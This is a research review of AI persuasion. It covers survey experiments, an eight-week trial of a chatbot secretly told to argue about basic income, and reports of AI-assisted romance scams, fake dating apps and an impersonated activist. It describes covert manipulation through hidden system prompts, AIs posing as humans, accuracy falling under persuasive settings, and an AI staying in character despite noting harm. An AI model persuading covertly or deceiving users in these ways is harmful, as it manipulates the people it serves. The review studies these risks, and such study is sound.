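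It is unknown whether any of the five operations changed opinions, and the Breakout Scale does not measure this. Some of the reactions would have needed very little persuasion. The Polish politician, for example, was on the far right in a country where many people already revile Bandera, and the story from Peru may have given him a chance to state a view he already held.

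## A single persuasive conversation compared with ads and static text

Most influence operations that have been uncovered had too few readers for anyone to judge how persuasive their text was. Survey experiments avoid this problem by recruiting people, showing them the message, and comparing their opinions afterwards with those of a control group. They measure the effect per person who sees the message, but not how many people would see it outside the experiment.

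In these experiments, a conversation of about ten minutes typically moves opinion by several points on a 100-point scale, and it persuades people more than a short text by the same AI. Much of the difference seems to come from how much information the chatbot supplies, and a longer text might supply as much.

### Chatbots that argued for a candidate

Lin and colleagues published *Persuading Voters Using Human-Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* in *Nature* in December 2025. They recruited more than 2,300 Americans two months before the 2024 presidential election, according to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026). Participants rated Donald Trump against Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, exchanged messages with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for one of them, and then rated them again. The chats lasted about six minutes, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing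 facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. The pro-Trump chatbot had a smaller effect on likely Harris voters, which Waldron puts at 1.51 points and Polskie Radio, citing one of the study's authors, puts at 2.3. These points measure how warmly people rated the candidates, not the share of voters who switched sides. Science News reports that the chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote.

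The effects were much larger elsewhere. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. The article's *Peer Review File* (2025) also reports a test of about 500 people in Massachusetts, in which chatbots shifted support for legalising psychedelics by between 10 and 23 points, depending on the group. The team argues that Americans had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris, that a few more facts made little difference. That fits the results, but the countries also differ in other ways, such as how polarised their voters are and how many parties they have.

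Lin and colleagues calculated that the chatbot conversations in the American experiment had about four times the effect of video ads tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. This comparison is weak because the ad figures come from other experiments, with different participants in different years. One reviewer asked the team to tone down its claim that the conversations outperformed traditional ads. A six-minute chat also differs from a short video in length, medium, author and content, so even a reliable gap would not show that the conversation itself caused it.

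### The same AI as a conversation and as a text

A better test has the same AI produce both the conversation and the static text. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) made this comparison as part of a much larger project, which tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, which averaged nine minutes and seven turns. Some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-4.5.

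| Model | Effect of the 200-word message | Effect of the conversation | Conversation's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 7.2 points | about 10.1 points | 2.9 points (41%) |
| GPT-4.5 | about 6.9 points | about 10.5 points | 3.6 points (52%) |

The team reported the leads, and the other two columns are calculated from them. The conversation was clearly more persuasive, but the message achieved about two thirds of its effect and takes only about a minute to read, so it had far more effect per minute of attention.

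This experiment kept the author constant but not the amount of material. A nine-minute conversation contains more arguments than a 200-word text, so its advantage could come from the extra arguments, the exchange itself, or both.

Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) also tried to keep the information constant in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*. Just before the 2024 election, they gave 5,432 American voters material that GPT-4o had written to refute false rumours, such as claims that many dead people remained on the electoral rolls. Some participants read it as articles, and others discussed the same points with a chatbot that followed a script. Control groups read articles or talked with a chatbot about other subjects, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read real articles that spread the rumours and rated their agreement with them from 0 to 10.

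The refutations lowered agreement with the rumours by 0.32 points on average across the two formats. A reduction of 0.20 points remained when the team surveyed participants again after the election. The team concluded that articles reduced belief in the rumours about as much as chatbots did. The chatbots had somewhat larger estimated effects on general trust in elections.

However, the experiment assigned 4,808 people to the chatbot and only 624 to the articles, too few to detect a moderate difference between the formats. A rough calculation from the published margins of error suggests the estimated gap could be off by about 0.33 points in either direction, which is as large as the chatbot's whole effect. If the chatbot were 50 percent more effective than the articles, the gap would be only about 0.11 points, and this experiment would probably miss it.

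The chatbot average also includes many people who barely used the chatbot. About 31 percent of those assigned to one sent fewer than three messages. When the team left them out, along with people who had spent under five seconds on an article page, the overall effect rose from 0.32 to 0.46 points. The higher figure is less reliable because the people who engaged may have been easier to persuade.

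*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that interactive AI messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But failing to find a clear difference is weaker evidence than the large, precise difference that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured. The best estimate is therefore that a conversation persuades people 40 to 50 percent more than a short text by the same AI. Nobody has established how a conversation compares with a text of equal length that people read to the end.

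Greater reach can easily outweigh an advantage of this size. If a conversation is 50 percent more persuasive than a text, the text still changes more minds in total once it reaches more than one and a half times as many people.

### More claims, and less accurate ones

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also tested which instructions made chatbots more persuasive, giving them one of eight sets at random. Instructions to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from research on human persuasion, moral reframing (fitting an argument to the listener's values) and deep canvassing (listening and sharing personal stories), did worse than the simple instruction.

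Giving the chatbot information about a participant's views or background so it could tailor its arguments added less than half a point on average, even though people often cite personalisation as the main danger of persuasive AI. Using larger models helped more, with each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training adding about 1.6 points.

Special training could add more than that. The team trained a second model to predict how much each reply would change a participant's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the second model rated most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An operator therefore doesn't need access to a leading company's best model to run a persuasive chatbot.

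The persuasive settings made the chatbots less accurate. When told to supply facts, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The team estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive settings would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30 percent of them would be inaccurate. Across all conditions, the chatbots averaged about six claims, 16 percent of which were inaccurate.

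False claims do not seem to persuade people better than true ones. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of the *Nature* and *Science* papers, told Science News that a chatbot asked for enough facts will "run out of good ones".

Lin and colleagues tested the importance of facts more directly by telling some chatbots in Canada and Poland not to use any. Those chatbots were much less persuasive. But a reviewer pointed out that the instructions also banned reasoning and critical thinking, so they may have made the chatbots worse at arguing in general.

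### Chatbots against expert persuaders

Comparing chatbots with human experts gives better evidence on why chatbots persuade. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had people and AI models argue for the same British policies in text chats, without telling participants which they were talking to. The human persuaders included professional fundraisers and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The researchers paid the debaters to study the issues in advance and offered bonuses of up to £1,000.

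| Persuader | Shift in opinion, compared with a non-political chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | about 13 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier chats. In the next round, the AI still led by 4.1 points.

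The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

The AI's advantage came from writing more, and faster, rather than from arguing better word for word. The limit changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so it is unclear which mattered most, but the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

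A long mass-posted article can also easily contain 37 claims, so it could match the AI's main advantage over human debaters. A conversation may give people an added reason to keep reading, because each batch of claims answers something they have just written. None of these experiments tested that explanation.

The AI also drew larger donations than the fundraisers did. The researchers gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. When the team offered participants a new £1 bonus four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

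### Newer models against campaign ads

For a broadcast campaign, the usual alternative to a chatbot is a professional ad, not a 200-word message. Chen and colleagues, whose cost framework uses the 13-point effect on immigration views, compared chatbots and ads within the same experiments. In the first, a three-minute video of a teacher explaining his support for the policy worked as well as the chatbot. The second used real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues. The chatbot did no better than these ads, which were slightly ahead on one of the two measures.

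Three of the same researchers then tested newer models. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, reported these increases in the share of people taking the advocated side:

| | Immigration | Minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign ad | 13.5 points | 5.9 points (from an earlier study) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 points | 15.9 points |
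| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 points | 14.1 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 points | 11.7 points |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 points | 12.7 points |

The immigration column is more reliable because the minimum wage ad failed to play. Participants saw a blank page, so the researchers took that ad's effect from their earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the two studies' participants. On immigration, the four chatbots had an average effect of 20.3 points, about 50 percent larger than the ad's.

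The researchers attribute the improvement since their earlier study to more capable models, but other changes may have contributed. The newer chatbots wrote a median of 614 words per conversation, compared with 281 in the earlier test against short ads. The researchers had also told the earlier chatbots to build rapport and show vulnerability, an approach drawn from research on canvassing. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that this style works relatively poorly, so the earlier experiments may have understated how persuasive those models could be.

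Chen, Kalla and Le ran a second experiment in November 2025 that included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and GPT-5. Claude models were the most persuasive across the two experiments and Grok the least. The instruction to supply facts, copied from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, did not help every model, and it cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7. Supplying more information therefore does not reliably make a chatbot more persuasive, even if it explains much of the difference in other experiments.

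### How long the effects last

Several of the teams surveyed participants again weeks or months later.

| Study | What people received | Follow-up | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | Conversation with GPT-4o | One month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues | Conversation with a chatbot | 41 days | About 34% |
| Chen and colleagues | Conversation with a chatbot | Five weeks | 57% |
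| Chen and colleagues | Three-minute video | Five weeks | 56% |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | Conversation with an AI | Five to ten months | 14% |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | Conversation with a person | Five to ten months | 5%, too small to distinguish from zero |

A third or more of the effect typically survives for a month, long enough to matter if the conversation happens shortly before an election. The video's effect lasted as well as the chatbot's, so these results don't suggest that people hold a view longer because they reached it in conversation. Chen and colleagues' percentages use the average of three questions. On the single question behind their cost estimate, a smaller share of the chatbot's effect survived, 5 of the original 13 points.

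All these figures describe one conversation, or at most a few separate ones on different issues. People who use a chatbot every day could hear the same argument many times. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues list as an open question whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

### What a persuaded voter costs

*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues, in the version of their paper published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*, estimate a cost of $48 to $75 per voter persuaded by chatbot and $100 by traditional methods. With 5 points of the effect left after a month, a campaign needs about 20 conversations to gain one supporter, which implies a cost of roughly $2.40 to $3.75 per conversation.

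At $48 to $75 each, the 57,000 votes in the team's projection would cost $2.7 million to $4.3 million. That is cheap, but a campaign with $100 million could not spend the rest the same way, because nearly everyone willing to talk to the chatbot for a dollar would already have done so. It could offer more money, but that would raise the price of every conversation.

Video ads can reach people who would never choose to discuss politics with a chatbot. At $100 per vote, $100 million in ads would win a million votes. The real number would probably be lower, since a campaign reaches the easiest voters first and repeated ads have less effect. Even so, video ads could win many more votes than chatbots despite costing more per vote, which is what the researchers mean when they say that traditional methods scale better.

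If the 20-point effect of the newer, more persuasive models faded at the same rate as the older 13-point effect, the cost would fall to between about $31 and $48 per voter, and the projected total would rise to about 89,000 votes. That is still less than 0.1 percent of the 130 million adults in the projection.

The calculation applies to an outside campaign that has to recruit people for each conversation. A company whose chatbot people already use would not have to pay to recruit them. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users across six leading chatbot services in March 2025, and they expect the risk to grow as more people use chatbots.

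### Paid participants

Researchers recruited nearly all the participants in these experiments from survey panels, and most paid them to take part. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues let participants leave after two turns without losing their fee, but they stayed for seven on average. This suggests the conversations held their interest, though they had already set aside time for a survey. Even in the election-rumour study, almost a third of the voters assigned to a chatbot hardly used it.

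A reviewer of Lin's article also warned that people who choose to spend several minutes talking to a chatbot, as the volunteers did, may be more open to new arguments than distracted or cynical voters. If so, even a campaign that got everyone to talk to its chatbot would have a smaller average effect than in the experiments.

Experiments on ads and articles have a similar weakness, because participants watch or read material they might otherwise skip. But a person can take in part of an ad while doing something else, whereas a conversation stops when the person stops writing. Experiments that pay participants therefore probably overstate the real-world influence of conversations more than that of ads, though nobody has measured by how much.

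Participants in Lin's experiments also knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes. The warning might have made them more resistant, or the scientific setting might have made the chatbot seem more neutral than one run by a campaign. Telling participants that the chatbot was an AI probably mattered little. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, a chatbot that claimed to be human was no more persuasive than one that identified itself as an AI.

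None of these experiments can show what happens when a chatbot raises politics with people who came to it for something else. In the eight-week trial that tested this, the covert arguments barely changed participants' opinions.

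## Eight weeks of covert persuasion by an everyday chatbot

On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, spent several hours bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa with people who had asked about other things. When someone asked it to confirm the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary, Grok discussed attacks on white farmers, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Euronews (2025) describes similar replies to questions about video games and the return of the HBO name.

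xAI traced the behaviour to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot before any user writes. An employee had changed the prompt to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic, Newsday (2025) reported, and xAI said the change broke its rules. The company later published the prompt, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

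Grok posted these replies publicly on X, where anyone could see that they were off topic. They stopped within hours, and many were deleted. A company that wanted to steer its users more carefully could tell its chatbot to argue a point mildly, only when the subject fitted, and in private conversations. Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot to test how well that would work.

Survey experiments could not answer the question because their participants talk only briefly with an unfamiliar chatbot. A chatbot that someone uses every day has weeks to earn their trust and repeat its arguments.

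### How the trial worked

In the summer of 2026, the team emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Fewer than one in a thousand enrolled. Those who did got a free chatbot with web search, voice conversations and a daily news digest, and could import their preferences from a chatbot they already used. The study's chatbot ran on DeepSeek V3.2 by default, with Claude Sonnet 5 as an option.

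For four weeks, the chatbot had no instructions about the topic of the main experiment. The team paid participants to complete tasks with it, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Their average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. On August 4, the team randomly divided the 3,160 participants who were still active into three groups.

| Group | People | Chatbot for the next eight weeks | Chat in the final survey |
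|---|---|---|---|
| Covert | 1,422 | Hidden instruction to argue against the user's view | Unrelated topic |
| Overt | 632 | No such instruction | Open argument against the user's view |
| Control | 1,106 | No such instruction | Unrelated topic |

The topic was universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, so their views should be fairly easy to change. It also comes up naturally in conversations about jobs, money and automation. AI companies have a plausible interest in it, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chairs a non-profit that has studied basic income as a response to jobs lost to AI.

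The chatbot's hidden instruction was to add one or two sentences for or against UBI when a conversation already touched on such subjects, "as a natural continuation, not a lecture". It could do this at most once per conversation and was not to mention UBI if no opening arose. Supporters of UBI got arguments against it, opponents got arguments for it, and people in the middle got arguments for one side, chosen at random. A second AI model checked whether each remark fitted the conversation, and the software deleted closing paragraphs that the model judged forced.

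### One conversation against eight weeks

At the end, 2,566 people answered three questions about UBI, then answered them again after the chat in the survey. This let the team measure both kinds of persuasion in the same population.

| Effect, with 95% confidence interval | Eight covert weeks | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of UBI | 0.034 SD (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) |
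| Yes/no support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The yes/no figures come from treating one of the questions as a ballot proposal and counting neutral answers as votes against. The team devised this measure after the trial, and the covert effect on this measure is indistinguishable from zero.

The 0.034 figure is barely statistically significant, and only because the team had registered in advance a one-sided test, which detects only movement in the direction the chatbot argued. The effect also did not visibly build up, as none of the seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks showed a detectable difference between the covert group and the others.

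The two columns also differ in timing. The overt effect was measured within minutes, while participants had seen some of the covert arguments weeks before they answered. The team had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 would have lasted.

### Why so few people met the arguments

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter UBI at least once, but after five weeks only about a third had. They then put an economics story at the top of the daily digest and added suggested conversation topics, many of them financial, to the home page. All three groups got these features. By the end, the chatbot had mentioned UBI to 60 percent of the covert group. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken 11 more weeks.

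The covert group held 92,308 conversations, about 65 per person, and the chatbot raised UBI in about 3.4 percent of them, partly because people seldom discussed anything related. Economic problems came up in 1.8 percent of conversations on the platform, and everyday money and work topics in 4.5 percent. The chatbot would have had even fewer chances to raise other political subjects, since immigration appeared in 0.3 percent of conversations and abortion in 0.04 percent.

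The chatbot also mentioned UBI in only 11 percent of the conversations where something the user wrote might have led to it. The team used software to identify these conversations and found about 18 per participant. A bolder instruction would have made the chatbot mention UBI in more of them, but it would also have produced more remarks that seemed out of place.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that persuading people is easier than getting their attention. The trial supports this, with the qualification that the chatbot had each user's attention dozens of times, but not for this subject.

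Even so, its exposure was far higher than that of the chatbot Chen and colleagues advertised on Meta's platforms. A company could also raise exposure by changing its home page, as the researchers did.

### Why the arguments moved people so little

Low exposure explains only part of the result, because even the people who got an argument for the assigned side moved only about 0.068 SD. That estimate assumes the hidden instruction affected no one else. It uses a 51-point rise in exposure rather than the 60 percent above because some mentions of UBI did not argue for the assigned side.

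The table shows the share of people reached times the effect on them, first with the trial's figures and then with one of those two figures increased.

| | Share reached | Effect on those reached | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial | 51% | 0.068 SD | about 0.034 SD |
| Everyone reached, same remarks | 100% | 0.068 SD | 0.068 SD |
| Same reach, as persuasive as the overt chat | 51% | 0.36 SD | 0.18 SD |

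The weakness of the covert remarks limited their effect more than their rarity did. The effect would have doubled if the remarks had reached everyone, but it would have been about five times as large if they had been as persuasive as the overt conversation.

The models were able to persuade people. Before the trial, the team had 1,000 paid volunteers talk with one of the models about UBI or another topic. When the models argued openly against the volunteers' views, DeepSeek shifted those views by 0.56 SD and Claude by 0.82 SD.

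Brevity is a more likely explanation. When the chatbot raised UBI covertly, the sentences naming it totalled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt chat. Earlier survey experiments found that chatbots persuade largely by supplying a lot of information, and two sentences leave little room for it. The chatbot also often acknowledged UBI's benefits before expressing doubt when arguing against it, but usually left out the drawbacks when arguing in favour. The covert effect was 0.057 SD on opponents of UBI and 0.022 SD on supporters, although the overt chat moved supporters more.

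Fading probably also explains some of the gap. Among people who had an opening for a UBI conversation within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect on those who received an argument was 0.14 SD, twice the overall figure and about two fifths of the overt effect rather than one fifth. These people selected themselves by what they chatted about, so the estimate is only suggestive, but it fits the survey experiments, in which much of the effect disappeared within weeks.

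### More exposure without more effect

If covert arguments accumulate, people who get more of them should shift their views further. To test this, the researchers reran each person's conversations from before the experiment with the hidden instruction and counted how often the chatbot would have raised UBI. They used this count to predict how many arguments each person would hear, because the experiment itself could not have influenced it. They couldn't rely on the number of arguments people actually heard, since those who heard many might differ in other ways from those who heard few.

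The third of participants with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but the effect on their opinions was no larger.

This is weaker evidence against repetition than it sounds. If the effect had grown in proportion to the number of conversations, it would have been about 0.05 SD in the top third and 0.02 SD in the bottom third. A rough calculation from the trial's overall margin of error suggests that a comparison between thirds could be off by almost 0.09 SD in either direction, so a difference of 0.03 SD would easily go undetected. The comparison is also only between about one conversation and about two, so the effect of twenty is still unknown.

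### What the covert effort cost the operator

On five-point scales, participants in the covert group agreed more than those in the control group that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points) and that it felt biased (by 0.12). They were also less willing to recommend it to a friend (by 0.13) and to keep using it (by 0.14).

These differences are small. The covert group trusted the chatbot as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. But the team paid everyone $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, which gave annoyed users a reason to stay. In a real market they could switch to a competitor for free, so the message counts are weak evidence of how many customers a company would lose.

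Participants rated the overt chat 1.55 SD higher than an unrelated chat on how much it tried to persuade them, compared with 0.13 SD higher for the covert chatbot. The overt chat was about twelve times as noticeable by this measure, but it was also about ten times as persuasive, so the covert approach gained the operator very little secrecy relative to how much it persuaded people.

The researchers also tested how appealing the two styles were. They took 437 real opening messages to which the chatbot had replied with a covert remark, generated an openly persuasive reply to each, and scored both replies with a model that predicts which answers users prefer. The covert reply scored higher in 67 percent of pairs. A model's prediction is weaker evidence than a user's choice, but this result agrees with the ratings.

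Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would struggle to persuade its users both effectively and secretly. They add that outsiders could catch an attempt by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers turn political. This would work best if the chatbot had the same instruction for every user. The trial's chatbot argued opposite sides to different users, so an auditor would need accounts with known opinions to find that pattern.

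Even a small average effect could decide a close vote. Suppose, as an invented example, that 4 million of a chatbot's users don't yet share its owner's view on a ballot measure. A shift of 1 percentage point would win over 40,000 of them. But the trial's margin of error allows anything from a gain of nearly 150,000 to a loss of more than 60,000, and people's views on most ballot issues are probably firmer than their views on UBI.

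### How often people discuss elections with Claude

The best opportunities for covert persuasion arise when users bring up politics themselves. In the September sample of US conversations with Claude, only 0.51 percent concerned elections or voting. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75 percent touched on politics, public policy or social issues, a broad category that includes academic research and help with government services.

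According to EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026), the 0.01 percent that asked for a voting recommendation is the upper end of Anthropic's confidence interval, so the true share is probably lower. Anthropic collected the sample during the last full week of the trial. On the trial's own platform, about 0.74 percent of conversations during the eight weeks were about the midterm elections.

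On Election Day, November 3, more than 5 percent of US conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). That was about ten times the share in a quiet week in September, so the September figure understates how much people rely on chatbots when they vote. About 10 percent of Election Day conversations touched on politics in some way. If someone hears an argument on the day they vote, its effect has almost no time to fade before they cast their ballot.

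Most of these people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, which analyzed a different set of Anthropic's data, also found that users got information rather than recommendations. However, a chatbot designed to nudge people could use such questions too, because it chooses which facts to mention and which sources to cite.

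Users were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in judicial races, ballot measures and other contests that get little coverage. Voters also tend to know least about these contests, so they have less to weigh against a chatbot's answer. The Los Angeles voter whom Claude advised on the mayoral primary had come with her own question, so Claude did not have to wait for an opening to discuss the election. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, she had also asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups.

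### What a more determined company could do

The trial gave covert persuasion several advantages it would lack elsewhere. People's views on UBI are easy to change, and politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election. The payments kept people chatting, and the redesigned home page steered them towards economics.

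The researchers also limited the chatbot's persuasiveness by deliberately keeping the instruction restrained and by changing only the system prompt. A company could also train its model to persuade. In the experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, such training made a small model about 50% more persuasive. The same gain here would raise the effect from 0.034 SD to about 0.05 SD, which is still small. Steering a chatbot towards biased sources might do more, but the trial did not test that for UBI.

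Participants had also used the chatbot for only about four weeks before the covert arguments began, while many people have used ChatGPT for years. People who already trusted the chatbot showed a larger effect, 0.060 SD against 0.021, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The consent form had warned everyone that they might encounter persuasive information, which may have put them on guard.

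It is hard to say whether these limits bias the results up or down on balance. Probably none of them hides an effect as large as the overt conversation's, since the covert remarks had a much smaller effect even when exposure was recent. But the trial covers only one issue and one cautious instruction. Shortly before the results appeared, Tadepalli (2026) argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that persuasion in studies does not translate into persuasion in the real world. The trial supports the narrower claim that a chatbot could still persuade people who had used one for months, as the overt chat showed, but that everyday use rarely produced the kind of conversation in which it could do so.

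### Subjects that users raise and return to

Before the main experiment, the researchers ran a pilot on the same platform. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, so it didn't need to find an opening to raise the topic. For half of the participants, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, play down the harms and search the web for supporting evidence. For the other half, it gave a balanced account.

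The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 SD, five times the average effect of the eight covert weeks on UBI. Three weeks later 0.10 SD remained, and after about nine weeks the effect was too small to detect. The team had not preregistered the pilot, and its instruction let the chatbot argue much more fully than the UBI instruction did. Still, the pilot shows that a chatbot can persuade people while hiding its intent, at least when the subject is certain to come up.

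Someone worried about an illness, a marriage or a theory about the world may raise it every evening, and nearly all the chatbot's replies will then be about that subject. By contrast, the average person in the covert group read perhaps a hundred words about UBI in eight weeks, scattered through conversations about other things.

The trial's chatbot also always argued against its users' beliefs, so its small effect is not evidence that long conversations with an agreeable chatbot about a user's own preoccupations are harmless.

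## Scams and impersonation carried on through private chat

A romance scammer chooses the subject in the first message and can stay on it for weeks, whereas the covert chatbot in the eight-week trial could argue about basic income only when its users happened to discuss something related. Scammers also want a payment or some other action from their targets, which may not require changing anyone's opinion.

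### A fake dating agency

In its February 2026 report, OpenAI describes a romance scam it named "Date Bait". The scammers, who very likely worked from Cambodia, targeted young men in Indonesia. They bought social media ads for a fake dating and escort service and aimed them at men interested in luxury. The ads led to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent the men on to Telegram. There, automated replies and human workers using ChatGPT kept up an increasingly sexual conversation. Later a "mentor" took over and pressed each man to pay for a series of tasks, each more expensive than the last. One letter the scammers showed ChatGPT demanded 20.5 million rupiah, about $1,200, to correct a nonexistent data error.

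OpenAI thinks the scammers probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. The scammers' messages suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify those claims.

The fake agency still relied on the broadcast channel, in the form of targeted ads, to find its audience. OpenAI considers these ads a key reason people responded. The men who clicked were already looking for company, so they needed less persuading once the chat began. A chatbot that has to interest the average person has a much harder task.

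### Dating apps where most of the matches were AI

The fake dating apps that Anthropic exposed in September 2026 relied more on automation. A studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 apps and to write messages for invented members. It advertised that all members were human, but about three quarters of the profiles that users saw were AI personas. In two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, mainly in the United States. Each person received an average of at most about 94 messages, or nearly seven a day.

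This is much better evidence of exposure than there is for LKM's 70 news sites. Claude wrote the messages, so Anthropic could count them, and the users were taking part in the conversations.

The studio made its money by keeping users chatting. They had a limited allowance of matches and messages and had to buy virtual coins to get more. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026), a Chinese news report on the case, points out that Anthropic did not give the users' losses, ages or sexes. Total losses could be large even if most users lost only a few dollars each.

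Some of the harm may not have been financial. In a small number of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the exchange could be harmful but stayed in character in its replies. In some of these conversations, users had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress.

The other quarter of the profiles belonged to real people the studio had hired. They made video calls and followed users on social media, which helped convince doubters that the app was genuine. Another AI model suggested replies for these workers to send.

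### The cloned activist

Anthropic linked the cloned activist account to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The operator had Claude read about 8,400 of the activist's Telegram posts to copy his writing style, then used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise an AI was involved.

The operator could skip building trust because the contacts already knew the activist. The Dark Clark operators took a similar shortcut by writing to Peruvian schools in the name of the schools' superiors.

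Nobody knows whether these conversations changed anyone's views. Anthropic's Category Two rating is based on material the group spread through its own media outlets and social media accounts. The chats could do harm without persuading anyone, because the group analysed about 52,000 archived messages and compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. A record of someone's political opinions could be dangerous there if the authorities obtained it.

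Another operator, based in China, used Claude to approach people in Syria who might have access to Uyghur armed units. The operator knew no Arabic, so Claude drafted messages in the local dialect and translated the replies as they came in. The operator offered money for information, but Anthropic describes only attempts at recruitment. Claude did the work of an interpreter, whether or not it made the approach more convincing.

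### A week of trust, then a request

Takedown reports cannot show how an AI compares with a human scammer, and many experiments on AI scams involve no human targets. In *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), for example, AI models played both sides of a marketplace scam.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which participants each texted two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The researchers told them that the study was about how people form relationships online. One partner was a person, and the other was an AI built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o and instructed to pass as human. Both partners followed a plan based on real scammers' playbooks, although the researchers kept the conversations platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

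Of the 22 people who finished, about ten (46 percent) installed the app that the AI recommended and about four (18 percent) installed the one that the human recommended. Participants also reported trusting the AI more and sent it most of their messages, and one said that talking to it was "almost addictive".

*Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) cites these results as direct evidence that AI already outperforms human operators at building trust and getting people to comply. The trial does not support such a strong conclusion, because the human partners were university recruits with six hours of training who chatted as part of their regular work. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice, and that many are desperate because their captors will punish them for missing a quota.

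The two requests also differed in that the human recommended a puzzle app and the AI recommended a productivity app, each with its own cover story. The AI had mentioned two days earlier that it was helping a friend improve the app, so installing it may have felt like a favour. Some participants may also have found a productivity app more useful.

With so few participants, chance could also explain part of the gap. Each participant had both partners, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many installed both apps. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, then six people installed only the AI's app and nobody installed only the human's. If the two partners were equally persuasive, a split that uneven would occur about 3 percent of the time. If nobody installed both apps, the figure would be about 18 percent, which is weak evidence of any difference.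 The statistical evidence for a difference in overall trust is stronger (p = 0.007).

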